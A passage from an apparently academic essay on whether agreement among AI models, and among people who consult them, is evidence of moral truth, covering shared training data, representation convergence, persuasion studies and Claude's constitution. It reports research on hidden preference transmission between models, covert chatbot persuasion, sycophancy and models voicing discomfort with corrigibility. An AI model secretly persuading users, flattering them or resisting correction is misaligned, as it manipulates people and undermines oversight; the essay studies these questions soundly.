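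The comparison of time to a river illustrates how agreement can arise from training text alone. Fifteen models from three companies keep producing it, but that doesn't show that time is really like a river. A moral opinion that is equally common in the training text could spread through models in the same way.

### Parents, copies and rules

Many models share more than training text, because developers often build a new model from an existing one. Kim and colleagues found that models with the same base architecture, or from the same company, were more likely to share their errors. Two of Meta's Llama models chose the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time, which is unsurprising because one is an adaptation of the other. More surprisingly, a model from Google and one from a company called Writer made the same mistake on more than 99 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although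 neither company has announced any connection between them. These two models are probably not independent sources of evidence.

According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 that one model can also pass a preference to another through data that never mentions it. They instructed a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of random-looking numbers. They then removed everything except the numbers and used them to train a "student" built on the same base model. When asked about its favourite animal, the student often said it loved cats.

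Hidden transmission could make related models share moral attitudes when they exchange data, but Nief and colleagues found the effect to be fragile. It appeared when they trained a small add-on to the model and vanished when they retrained the whole model. It also depended on the wording at the start of the conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 98 per cent of its answers when a test began with the same standard instruction as its training, and in about 1 per cent when the instruction was different. Hidden transmission is therefore unlikely to explain much of the agreement between models from rival companies, which in any case seldom share a base.

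Open copying is a more plausible cause. A developer can train a model directly on answers written by another company's model, and chatbot text now fills many of the websites from which developers collect data. Jiang and colleagues mention both shared data and contamination by chatbot text as possible reasons for the similarity they found, but they could not check because the companies do not disclose enough about their training. A model that learned its view of euthanasia this way adds little evidence beyond what the original model provides.

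The rules that developers set are another source of agreement. Machidon and colleagues trace the second stage of training to a short line of influential papers, including one that described a good assistant as helpful, honest and harmless. Two companies that adopt this aim will both produce models that condemn deceit. The models agree because people at both companies read the same paper and chose the same aim. If those people chose honesty because honesty is right, their choice deserves whatever weight we give to human moral opinion in general, but the models' verdicts add no further weight.

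Models should differ where their developers' rules differ, and the clusters that Kirgis found are consistent with this. Such differences show that models from separate companies are not perfect copies of one another. But if a model differs from others because its developer wanted it to, that difference does not make it more independent of its developer.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

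The common causes considered so far compete with truth as explanations of agreement. Another view is that models grow alike because they all model the same world. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) hypothesize that very different models, trained on different kinds of data, are converging on a single statistical picture of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. Text and photographs are like those shadows, and reality is what casts them.

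Inside a model, every word or image becomes a long list of numbers. One model's numbers can't be compared directly with another's, so Huh and colleagues compared which items each model places close together. They gave pictures to models trained only on images and the pictures' captions to models trained only on text, then found each item's nearest neighbours in both. The score is the proportion of neighbours that the two models have in common. Suppose we take the ten pictures nearest to a picture of a lighthouse. If two of their captions are also among the ten nearest to the lighthouse's caption, the score for that item is 0.2.

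The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the image models. Among 78 image models, the more competent ones also resembled one another more closely. Huh and colleagues propose three reasons. Fewer ways of representing the world work for many tasks than for one, larger models are more likely to find the best of these, and training favours simple solutions.

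This seriously challenges the idea that agreement between models must come from shared text, because an image model is not trained on text. But the highest scores for text and images were only around 0.16, where 1 would be a perfect match, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or real disagreement. They add that AI researchers often try to imitate human thinking, which could itself make models converge.

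Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common ways of measuring similarity favour large models. Longer lists of numbers can look similar by chance, and a model with more layers gives researchers more chances to find a good match. To correct for this, they shuffled the data so that captions no longer matched their pictures, measured how similar the models still appeared, and counted only similarity above that level. Most of the convergence in the overall arrangement of items then disappeared, but the models still agreed about which items are neighbours. For example, models might agree that a lighthouse is near a harbour but not about how far it is from everything else. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) similarly notes that the link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models appears only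 on the nearest-neighbour measure.

Others doubt the philosophical part of the hypothesis. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models' representations align but objects that Huh and colleagues never make clear what the representations are supposed to be converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations between models cannot show what their representations are about. These objections matter less to the present argument than they might seem to, because a model trained only on pictures and one trained only on text do share some structure, even if nobody can say exactly what a Platonic representation is. The natural explanation is the world that both pictures and text depict.

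### From facts to values

Mazeika and colleagues suggest that models' values may converge as their factual descriptions do. Models certainly represent moral ideas. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers can tell from a model's internal activity whether a text concerns care, loyalty or another moral foundation. It also mentions less flattering findings, for example that models adapt their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking.

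A model can represent a moral idea accurately even if the idea is false, just as a historian can know precisely what medieval judges thought of witches even though the judges were wrong. A model trained to predict what people write needs to represent the fact that people call slavery wrong, and it would need to represent this fact equally well if slavery were permissible and everyone were mistaken. Models that converged on an accurate picture of human moral opinion would therefore be tracking a sociological truth about what people believe, rather than a moral truth.

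The evidence for the Platonic hypothesis is impressive because pictures and text provide two routes to the same objects. A camera records a cat regardless of what anyone has written about cats. It is hard to find a second such route to moral truth. A photograph of a flogging shows the wounds and perhaps the victim's expression, but on the kind of realism that Street attacks, the flogging's wrongness is a further fact that the photograph does not record. A reviewer of the original paper similarly asked how an image could convey the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues accept that models cannot converge on information that only some of them receive.

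Their remarks about bias are also discouraging for a realist. On their hypothesis, larger models should exaggerate the prejudices in their training data less than smaller ones do. But this means only that larger models will reflect those prejudices more accurately, and even a perfect model of prejudiced text will be prejudiced.

The hypothesis extends to values more easily if moral truths are facts about what helps people live together or get what they want, as Arvan's enlightened self-interest realism holds. Records of revolts, famines, treaties and prices contain information about which institutions work. A model that understood human affairs well enough might infer from them that slavery serves most people badly, even if the writers of its training text believed otherwise. We can test whether models reason this way or simply repeat what the text says about slavery.

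### Models trained on separate texts

The simplest test is to train models on different text. Several groups have recently trained models only on writing up to a fixed date, so that nothing later can influence them. The largest discussed here is talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained on 260 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of English published before 1930. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller one whose training text stops at 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents one trained on classical Chinese.

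Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, had talkie complete sentences about contested moral questions. They adapted twelve questions from old opinion surveys, sampled many answers to each and prioritized the position that appeared most often. In talkie's completions, the death penalty for murder was justifiable because no punishment could be too severe for so dreadful a crime, and striking a misbehaving child was also justifiable. On marriage between people of different races, it generated the statement that "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". People who tried to predict talkie's answers afterwards had a lower opinion of the morals of a century ago.

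The Polish models behaved similarly when the researchers gave them the opening words of an article on "the Jewish question in Galicia". The smaller one continued with the stereotype of the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, and the larger one with invented population statistics. The prompt invited such writing, and a neutral opening about news from Warsaw produced only a birth notice. Still, the models had clearly learned the prejudices of their sources.

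We would expect these results if models take their values from their training text. The results are only weak evidence against the idea that capable reasoning corrects those values, because the historical models are small and reason poorly by current standards. Someone who thinks moral insight comes with ability can reply that talkie is not yet capable enough.

A better experiment would therefore train models of increasing size on each of several separate bodies of text and test whether their verdicts converge as the models improve. The most informative questions would be those on which nearly all of the text agrees on an answer now considered wrong. If larger models trained on pre-1840 Chinese and pre-1913 English both began to condemn practices that almost every writer in their training text accepted, that text could not easily explain the change. If each model only reproduced the views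 in its own training text more accurately, the growing similarity of today's models would look like a result of the text they share.

A base model is awkward to question, so researchers have to teach it to hold a conversation in a second stage of training. Modern examples at this stage would also teach it modern values, which could spoil the result. Luo and colleagues reduce this danger by restricting the answers in their conversational training to vocabulary from the historical sources. Those words can still express modern opinions, however, so it would also matter who or what composed the answers. Yakura and colleagues point out that no available pair of models differs only in the date at which the training text ends. The models also differ in size, style and ability, any of which might affect a moral verdict.

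*Chronologic* (2026) cautions that surviving writing is a biased sample of the past, and that a model trained on it may not speak from any particular point of view. Slaves and peasants left few books, so a model that defended slavery might reflect the opinions of people who could afford to publish. The training texts in different languages are also not fully separate. Polish and English authors before 1913 read the same Bible and many of the same philosophers, which makes classical Chinese a more valuable comparison than a second European language. Even fully separate texts would share whatever natural selection had contributed to their authors' views, because all the authors were human.

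## People who rely on the same AI systems

Language models can also create agreement among the people who use them. People in a farming town in India and a suburb in Ohio might once have formed their opinions about assisted dying from different scriptures, newspapers and relatives. If they now ask the same few chatbots about it, they may come to agree because they received the same answer. Trade, conquest and missionaries spread beliefs between societies long before AI, but a company that changes a popular model can affect its users in every country at once.

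Some made-up numbers illustrate how much evidence this could destroy. Ten groups each judge a claim C. Left alone, a group accepts C with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false, so each acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and ten conditionally independent acceptances have a ratio of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Now let all ten consult one AI system that is exactly as reliable as they are. Each group adopts the system's answer half the time and otherwise keeps its own. If the system endorses C, a group accepts it with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if C is true and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 if C is false. If the system rejects C, the chance that all ten accept it anyway is small enough to ignore. The probability that all ten accept C is therefore about

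0.6 × 0.8¹⁰ = 0.064 if C is true,

0.4 × 0.7¹⁰ = 0.011 if C is false,

and the ratio falls from 58 to 5.7. Each group is right as often as before, but all ten now accept a false claim about a hundred times as often.

Whether real groups resemble these depends on what people take from the systems they use. They might pick up a system's wording, its opinion on a particular issue or its underlying values, and the evidence for these effects differs greatly.

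### Wording

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and to write an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some wrote alone, and the others could accept suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o as they typed. The average similarity between an Indian's essay and an American's, on a measure that scores identical texts as 1, was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. A simple program trained to identify a writer's country was right 90.6 per cent of the time without AI and 83.5 per cent with it. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 per cent, which is not far above guesswork.

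Most of the shift was towards American style. Indians who described the festival of Diwali without AI mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while those who used it wrote more about sweets, gifts and family gatherings. Grammar correction does not explain the change, because the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both countries.

Some of this similarity arises simply because the same model supplied about half the text of the Indians' essays and two fifths of the Americans'. There is less evidence that it changed what people liked. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and sushi appeared as a favourite in three Indian essays written with AI and in none written without it. Indians chose an Indian public figure 54 per cent of the time without AI and 44 per cent with it. In a study of this size, these differences are too small to show that anyone's preferences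 changed.

A newer experiment with Japanese and American participants, *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026), also found that AI drafts altered people's style, most strongly when the AI and the user were culturally mismatched. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, review many such findings and propose a mechanism. A model trained to predict the next word tends to produce common continuations rather than rare ones. People pick up its phrases in their own writing, which later models then learn from, so each round could narrow the range further. They cite evidence that writing on Reddit and in scientific journals is already becoming less varied.

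Two people can use the same phrase and still disagree, so similar wording is poor evidence of similar beliefs. But relying on the same AI system still weakens arguments from matching details, such as two societies' identical lists of exceptions to a ban on killing. If both societies had drafted their codes with the same assistant, we would expect the lists to match whether or not the exceptions were right.

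### Opinions on particular issues

AI systems can be very good at changing people's opinions when instructed to. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a policy on a scale of 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had prepared in advance and could win cash prizes. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the groups of human persuaders.

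Most people, however, do not use chatbots to debate policy. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they gave some participants a version that looked for natural openings to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The others kept the ordinary version, and some of them had one conversation at the end with a chatbot that openly argued against their opinion. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted support for a specific proposal by about 1 percentage point, too uncertain to distinguish from zero, although a finer scale showed a small effect. The single open conversation shifted support by 21 points.

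Covert persuasion failed partly because the subject rarely came up. Four in ten participants in the covert group never saw it mentioned, although the researchers added news stories and conversation starters to create openings. Velez and colleagues estimate that even among people who received a covert argument, the effect was only about a fifth as large as that of the open conversation, so a passing remark seems to persuade much less than a sustained argument.

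This is reassuring about secret campaigns, but less so about agreement that arises without any campaign. People who ask a chatbot whether assisted dying is wrong start the conversation themselves, and the company behind it need not be trying to persuade anyone. The experiment's chatbot was also designed to argue against whatever each user believed, so it pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions rather than toward one opinion.

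*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used a setting closer to ordinary consultation. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models instructed to act as discussion partners but not to persuade. Three quarters of the participants discussed policy proposals, and the rest talked about travel. About 44 per cent of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. The models came from six companies, one of them Chinese, yet they had similar effects on opinion, with no reliable difference between them. Groups that rely on rival systems may therefore be under much the same influence, as we would expect from the resemblance between the models.

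Distrusting a foreign system may not protect people much from its influence either. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), people's attitudes changed after a conversation with an AI regardless of whether they thought the model was American or Chinese.

It is less clear how long such changes last. The 21-point shift comes from a survey participants completed immediately after the conversation. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues had a chatbot present social media favourably to people paid to discuss it. The effect was 0.17 standard deviations at first and 0.10 three weeks later.

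### Moral judgements and underlying values

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, studied 124 people who first judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with one of two chatbots, one that reasoned from strict moral rules and one that reasoned from whatever would produce the most wellbeing. Each chatbot drew people towards its own principles. Immediately afterwards, each chatbot's users scored 0.9 to 1 standard deviation higher on its kind of reasoning than the other chatbot's users. Two weeks later, when everyone judged the dilemmas alone again, the gaps were still 0.5 to 0.7 standard deviations.

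In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, then discussed some of them with a chatbot. The chatbot argued for leniency when a person's rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below. The low ratings rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4 and were at 4.7 about two weeks later. The high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out the tendency of extreme ratings to drift towards the middle when people repeat them as an explanation. Ratings hardly changed for acts that participants did not discuss in moral terms.

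Even large changes of this kind need not increase agreement. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) used two dilemmas about killing one person to save several, either by diverting a runaway trolley or by pushing someone off a footbridge. After an AI presented a counterargument, 32 per cent of participants reversed their judgement of the trolley case and 37 per cent reversed their judgement of the footbridge case. But if 60 per cent of a group favour diverting the trolley and a third of each side switch, 53 per cent will favour it afterwards, which leaves the group more evenly split than before.

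These experiments provide fairly good evidence that a conversation can change how someone judges the cases it covers, and that the change can last at least two weeks. They are weaker evidence that it changes underlying values. Lyu's participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time and may have remembered the chatbot's arguments. Teng's participants became more lenient or stricter about particular acts, but their views on how severely to punish those acts changed much less consistently. But in a second experiment, Lyu and colleagues found that the chatbots also influenced opinions on public policy, so people may have learned more than a set of answers.

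Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) measured values more directly in *Deflecting the Value Compass*. They asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in a city where one's partner does not want to live. Before writing about the second of three dilemmas, most participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the rest read a fixed text that restated the considerations. The models had instructions not to recommend anything. After each dilemma, participants completed a standard questionnaire about what matters to them.

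All three models shifted people's priorities towards personal goals, such as achievement, and away from social ones, such as tradition and concern for others. The shift was 0.3 to 0.4 points on a six-point scale, and it had almost disappeared by the next dilemma in the same session, which lasted about half an hour. Such a shift doesn't necessarily make people more alike, because if everyone moves equally, the differences between them stay the same. Participants' values and advice became no more alike by any measure the researchers used, though with 50 people per group they could have missed a modest change.

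AI assistance clearly makes people's writing more alike while they use it, and it can change opinions on particular issues for some weeks. There is little evidence so far that it makes the deeper values of different cultures converge. But the experiments on moral judgement lasted only weeks and did not compare cultures, and Sourati and colleagues point out that long-term studies of how reliance on these systems affects thinking are lacking. The existing studies could easily miss a change in values that took place over twenty years.

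### Systems that preserve disagreement

Chatbots may also keep people's opinions apart, because they tend to tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. A system that remembers its users' past conversations could give a socialist and a libertarian different answers to the same question. Hewitt and colleagues found that opinions became slightly more spread out after people discussed policy proposals with an AI, though the increase was not clearly larger than among those who talked about travel. In earlier experiments, people who discussed the same proposals with one another moved closer together in their opinions.

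Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether sycophancy drives people apart. Their 1,500 participants each faced ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and what a share price would do. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then consulted an AI before deciding. The AI gave 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Its advice still brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82 per cent of the 249 researchers who predicted the result had expected it to push them further apart. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the AI more sycophantic, the effect was weaker, but the advice still did not drive people apart.

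AI can also introduce people to arguments they would not otherwise hear. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to an opposing view when they thought an AI had written it. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with an AI reduced people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days but did not increase it, even when the AI was instructed to reinforce those beliefs. Lower confidence may make it easier for people to agree, or it may have no effect on agreement.

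### Shared reasons and shared influence

If a hundred mathematicians accept a theorem after reading the same proof, their agreement is good evidence despite its common source, because any of them could have found a mistake. Agreement among people who check an AI system's argument before accepting it may be good evidence for the same reason. People who accept the conclusion because the system sounds confident add almost no evidence beyond the system's answer itself.

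Questions with known answers provide the clearest test. In the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, AI advice improved people's accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with correct answers. People with opposite leanings also moved closer together when the AI stated more objective facts. At least some of this agreement therefore came from correct, shared information.

Moral and political questions have no answer key, so Hewitt and colleagues used human deliberation as a standard. In a deliberative poll, randomly selected citizens read balanced material, question experts and discuss the issues in small groups. Across 65 proposals, the AI conversations tended to shift average opinion in the same direction as earlier deliberative polls had. People who talked to the AI about travel showed no such pattern. We would expect the AI conversations and the polls to agree if participants in both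 had responded to the same good reasons. But they might also have responded to the same conventional opinions, since the experts who prepared the reading material and the people who wrote the models' training text had much in common.

Another test is to have the AI argue for opposite conclusions. If people respond mainly to good reasons, the better-supported conclusion should persuade more people. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, the chatbot that argued for moral rules and the one that argued for utilitarianism were about equally persuasive. A society that used only one of them would have moved towards that chatbot's view, whether or not the view is right. Agreement among its members would mostly reflect which chatbot they had used.

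The research on persuasion also gives reason to be cautious about information. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage over debaters disappeared when it had to write as briefly and as slowly as they did, so the advantage came from how much it could say. A long list of facts can help people judge better, but an advocate can also compile one for the wrong side, and people in every group will have trouble noticing what it leaves out.

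### Recording judgements before people consult a system

Agarwal and colleagues could not tell what their participants would have written without AI, because nobody had asked the same people to write about the same topics beforehand. Recording each group's judgement before it consults a common system would provide the missing baseline.

Suppose we know that all ten groups in the example now accept C. The table shows how much this supports C, depending on how many groups accepted it before they consulted the system. To calculate the ratio, we multiply by 1.5 for each group that originally accepted C, divide by 1.5 for each group that rejected it, and multiply once more by about 1.5 because the later judgements show that the system endorsed C.

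| Groups that accepted C beforehand | Groups that accept C now | Likelihood ratio in favour of C |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 86 |
| 7 | 10 | 7.6 |
| 5 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.3 |
| No record | 10 | 5.7 |

In every row the groups now agree completely. But if only three of them accepted C while they were independent, the evidence as a whole counts against C. An observer without the record could not tell this case from the one in which all ten had accepted C from the start.

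The calculation assumes that groups adopt the system's answer without assessing its reasons. If they assess those reasons, the seven groups that changed their minds may have learned something, and their new judgements deserve more weight. To test this, researchers could ask members of each group for their judgement, confidence and reasons before they see anyone else's. They could then randomly assign some members to consult the system, some to read the same facts without its conclusion, some to hear an equally long case for the opposite conclusion and some to receive no help. Everyone would answer again immediately afterwards and several months later.

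If the facts alone changed people's minds as much as the system did, and the opposite case persuaded few, the new agreement would probably come from shared reasons. If people mostly moved towards whichever conclusion they heard, the agreement would come from shared influence, and their earlier judgements would be better evidence. The group that received no help matters because people may change their answers for other reasons, such as the news or second thoughts. People may also be reluctant to abandon a judgement they have already given, so researchers should ask some participants only for a later judgement and compare their answers with everyone else's.

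This becomes harder as more people use AI. Conlon and Schwardmann report that ChatGPT alone had reached a billion weekly users by 2026, and people who never use a chatbot still read what others write with one. A judgement recorded today may therefore already reflect years of indirect influence. Surveys that began long before chatbots existed, such as the World Values Survey, are a partial substitute. Researchers can use its data to see whether different countries' answers now begin to converge. But the data don't include people's reasons, so researchers can't tell whether people found the same arguments convincing or merely heard the same advice.

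## Future populations made by different designers

A designed population is a group of minds whose values a designer chose or instilled through training. People who ask a chatbot about assisted dying usually already have an opinion, but future minds may have none until somebody gives them some. We can only guess what natural selection favoured among our ancestors, but a designer may have written down exactly which beliefs a population should have and why they would be profitable.

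### A model that approves of its own constitution

The nearest thing to such a mind today is a language model whose developer has described the character it should have. Anthropic published a description of this kind, *Claude's Constitution*, in January 2026 and uses it to train Claude. Askell and Carlsmith write that they hope Claude will endorse the document's values after careful reflection, because they expect merely imposed values to be brittle. They also acknowledge that the document directly shapes Claude's behaviour, that a model may unknowingly come out of training with flawed values, and that a commercial incentive might affect which traits Anthropic encourages.

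Claude's approval of the document is weak evidence that the document is right, because a model trained on a worse document would probably approve of that one too. If training makes the probability of approval 0.95 when the document is right and 0.90 when it is wrong, the likelihood ratio is only 1.06.

Anthropic showed four models the full text of *Claude's Constitution* and asked each of them 25 times whether they endorsed it, according to a summary of the results that is also titled *Claude's Constitution*. Claude Mythos Preview began all 25 answers with a yes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly endorsed the text in 48 per cent of its answers and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 16 per cent. All four read the same document, so these differences must come from the models and are not evidence about whether the document is right.

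Every endorsement from Mythos Preview included the caveat that asking a model to judge the text that shaped it is circular, and Anthropic treats this circularity as a known limitation. The caveat does not remove the problem, since a model trained on a bad constitution could produce the same caveat just as easily.

Suppose a second developer writes a different constitution, trains a model on it, and finds that this model also approves of its own constitution. The two models are approving of different documents, so they do not agree in the way that Lewis's witnesses did. If the documents conflict, at least one of the models has approved of a mistake, which confirms that training can produce approval whether or not the values are right.

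Swapping the documents would be more informative. If the second model judged the first developer's text right and its own text wrong on some point, its training on its own text would not explain that judgment. Even then, the two developers' rules may overlap, and both models have read much of what people have written about ethics.

### Three designers and three beliefs

Suppose three designers each make a population of artificial minds to look after elderly people, and that all three populations approve of their lives and values. They also agree on some more specific claims:

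- Caring for people is a good way to spend a life. Every designer wanted its population to believe this.
- A promise to someone who has since died is still binding. No designer had thought about the question.
- Nobody should make any more minds like them. Every designer hoped to sell more, and trained its population to see nothing wrong with that.

Each agreement supports the claim less if the population was likely to believe it anyway. The numbers below are made up, and the last column assumes for now that the populations are conditionally independent.

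| Belief | Probability that a population holds it if it is true | Probability if it is false | Ratio for one population | Ratio for three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring is a good life | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Promises to the dead are binding | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Nobody should make more such minds | 0.06 | 0.02 | 3 | 27 |

Support rises down the table because the designers' aims explain each successive belief less well. If a population would think that caring is a good life with probability 0.97 even if it were not, the ratio for that belief cannot exceed 1/0.97, or about 1.03, because no probability exceeds 1. The limit is 5 for the belief about promises and 50 for the objection to making more minds.

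These ratios are upper limits, and a debunker can deny that the actual ratios are above 1. A faulty training method might be just as likely to turn a population against its designer's plans when they are harmless as when they are wrong. The figure of 0.06 is based on the assumption that minds clever enough to run a care home have some small chance of noticing a real wrong that their designer overlooked. Anyone certain that such minds lack this ability would put 0.02 in both columns, and the agreement would then provide no evidence.

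### Willing servants

Contentment with serving is a realistic example, because philosophers already disagree about whether anyone should produce it. Petersen, in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defends designing robots that want to serve human ends. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, replies that makers would impair such minds' autonomy by choosing their desires to suit the makers' interests. Their dispute is about whether the designers would be acting wrongly, but we can use their examples to ask how much evidence the servants' approval would provide.

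Bales imagines servants who are about as intelligent as people and want nothing unrelated to their service. They enjoy the work, could leave at any time, and were created wanting to serve, so nobody had to erase any earlier desires. An inspector who interviewed them would find no complaints and no coercion. Their staying would not be informative either, because their designer made them want to stay.

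Bales begins with Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, in which the authorities give babies of a servile caste electric shocks while showing them flowers, so that they will grow up to dislike nature and keep the factories busy. If every adult in that caste agreed that flowers were horrible, their agreement would be evidence of what the factories needed, but not of whether flowers are horrible.

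Bales also borrows an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele about two graduate students. Ann is industrious and Beth is not, until a dean hypnotises Beth to make her just like Ann. Bales uses the case to show that autonomy depends on how people came by their desires as well as on what those desires are. How people came by their views also affects whether those views are good evidence. If Ann says that research is worth the sacrifices, she may have discovered this by doing it. Beth would say so whether or not it was, and so would a hundred other students the dean had hypnotised.

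One could answer that the servants cannot be wrong in believing that their lives are good, because a good life just is one that the person living it enjoys. On that theory, their designers made the belief true by making them content. Each population's contentment is then enough to prove its own belief, and agreement between populations adds no evidence.

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that if we make minds that deserve as much consideration as human beings, we should give them self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than ours. Bales suspects that a designed mind can be autonomous if its maker chose its goals for the mind's own flourishing and left it substantial freedom in how to pursue them. This freedom would also make a population's approval of its life better evidence that the life is good. If a free population approves with probability 0.8 when its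 life is good and 0.4 when it is not, three such populations judging independently are 8 times as likely to all approve if their lives are good as if they are not.

Without that freedom, we would lose the kind of complaint that drove many past reforms. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn in their essay for Forethought that designers could make digital minds that never complain and even enjoy their servitude, although the arrangement might still be wrong.

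### Shared aims, shared methods and contact

The three care populations might agree because their designers were alike. Designers who attended the same universities or grew up in the same culture will tend to want similar things from the minds they make. Designers with no connection to each other may still share a commercial interest, because families everywhere would rather hire a cheerful carer than a resentful one. Each designer then has a reason to aim at contentment without copying anyone, much as the same selection pressure can act on species from separate planets.

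Designers can also consult the same advisers or copy each other's documents. The people outside Anthropic who commented on drafts of Claude's constitution included AI researchers, a Catholic bishop and MacAskill. A rival that consulted the same people could write its own document from scratch and still receive much of the same advice. It could also copy Anthropic's text, which anyone may use without permission.

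Shared aims matter most for beliefs that the designers intended, but a shared method is the greater danger for beliefs that nobody intended, such as the one about promises to the dead. Askell and Carlsmith explain that training Claude in even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects. They worry, for instance, that a model that learned always to recommend professional help, even when this did not serve the person, might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. Similarly, three designers who each rewarded their carers for keeping appointments might all produce minds that feel bound by promises to the dead, because they used the same training, even though none of them aimed at that belief.

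Populations may also influence one another. Several Claude models commented on drafts of the constitution and wrote first versions of some passages, so later models learn from a text that earlier ones helped write. If the later models agree with the earlier ones about that text, we should not count them as separate judges. The care populations could influence each other more directly, by talking or by training on each other's records.

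A designer could test whether training aims explain agreement between populations by varying those aims. One population could receive training that favours a claim, another training that opposes it, and a third no training on it. If all three came to accept the claim, the designer's aims could not explain the agreement, though a shared training method still might.

### How an objection could have a common cause

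All three populations object to making more minds, which goes against what every designer wanted. This rules out the simplest explanation of their agreement, that the designers intended it, but other explanations that have nothing to do with truth remain. The populations may all have learned from human writing that condemns slavery. They may have a selfish motive, since new carers would compete with them for work. Or the designers may all have used a training method that tends to make minds suspicious of their makers.

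Something similar may have happened in Anthropic's test. When asked what made them most uncomfortable, all four models named corrigibility, which here means not undermining legitimate human efforts to correct or stop them. They could have learned this objection from the constitution, the text they were criticising. The constitution tells Claude to give such oversight a very high priority, which makes the models' agreement look contrary to the designer's wishes, but Askell and Carlsmith also write in it that there is "something uncomfortable" about asking Claude to act in a way its ethics might ultimately reject.

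Common causes are especially damaging to agreement of this kind. In the example, three independent populations would all object with probability 0.06³, or 0.000216, if the objection is sound, and 0.02³, or 0.000008, if it is not. Now add a chance of one in a thousand that a shared flaw in training made all three object, whether or not they were right. The probabilities become

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000216 = 0.001216 if the objection is sound,

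0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000008 = 0.001008 if it is not,

and the ratio falls from 27 to 1.2. A single population that objected would still have a ratio of 2.9, because one objection is not rare enough to make the flaw a likely explanation. As with the unanimous witnesses, more agreement has produced less support.

The same chance of a shared flaw would matter much less for the belief about promises, because three independent populations would all hold that belief by mistake with probability 0.2³, or 0.008, which is eight times the chance of the flaw. The ratio would fall only from 3.4 to about 3.1. Agreement on something the designers opposed can therefore provide the most support, but only if we can be very confident that the agreement has no common cause.

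### Populations that nobody kept

Suppose designers made twenty populations for this work and kept only the three that approved of their lives. A visitor to those three would find unanimous approval whether or not their lives were good, so the unanimity has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence either way.

The complete record could show a great deal. Let each population approve with probability 0.5 if lives of this kind are good and 0.15 if they are not. A visitor who thinks that only three populations ever existed will calculate a ratio of (0.5/0.15)³, or 37, in favour of such lives. Someone who knows about the other seventeen, all of which disapproved, will instead calculate

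(0.5/0.15)³ × (0.5/0.85)¹⁷ = 0.0045,

which is about 220 to 1 against.

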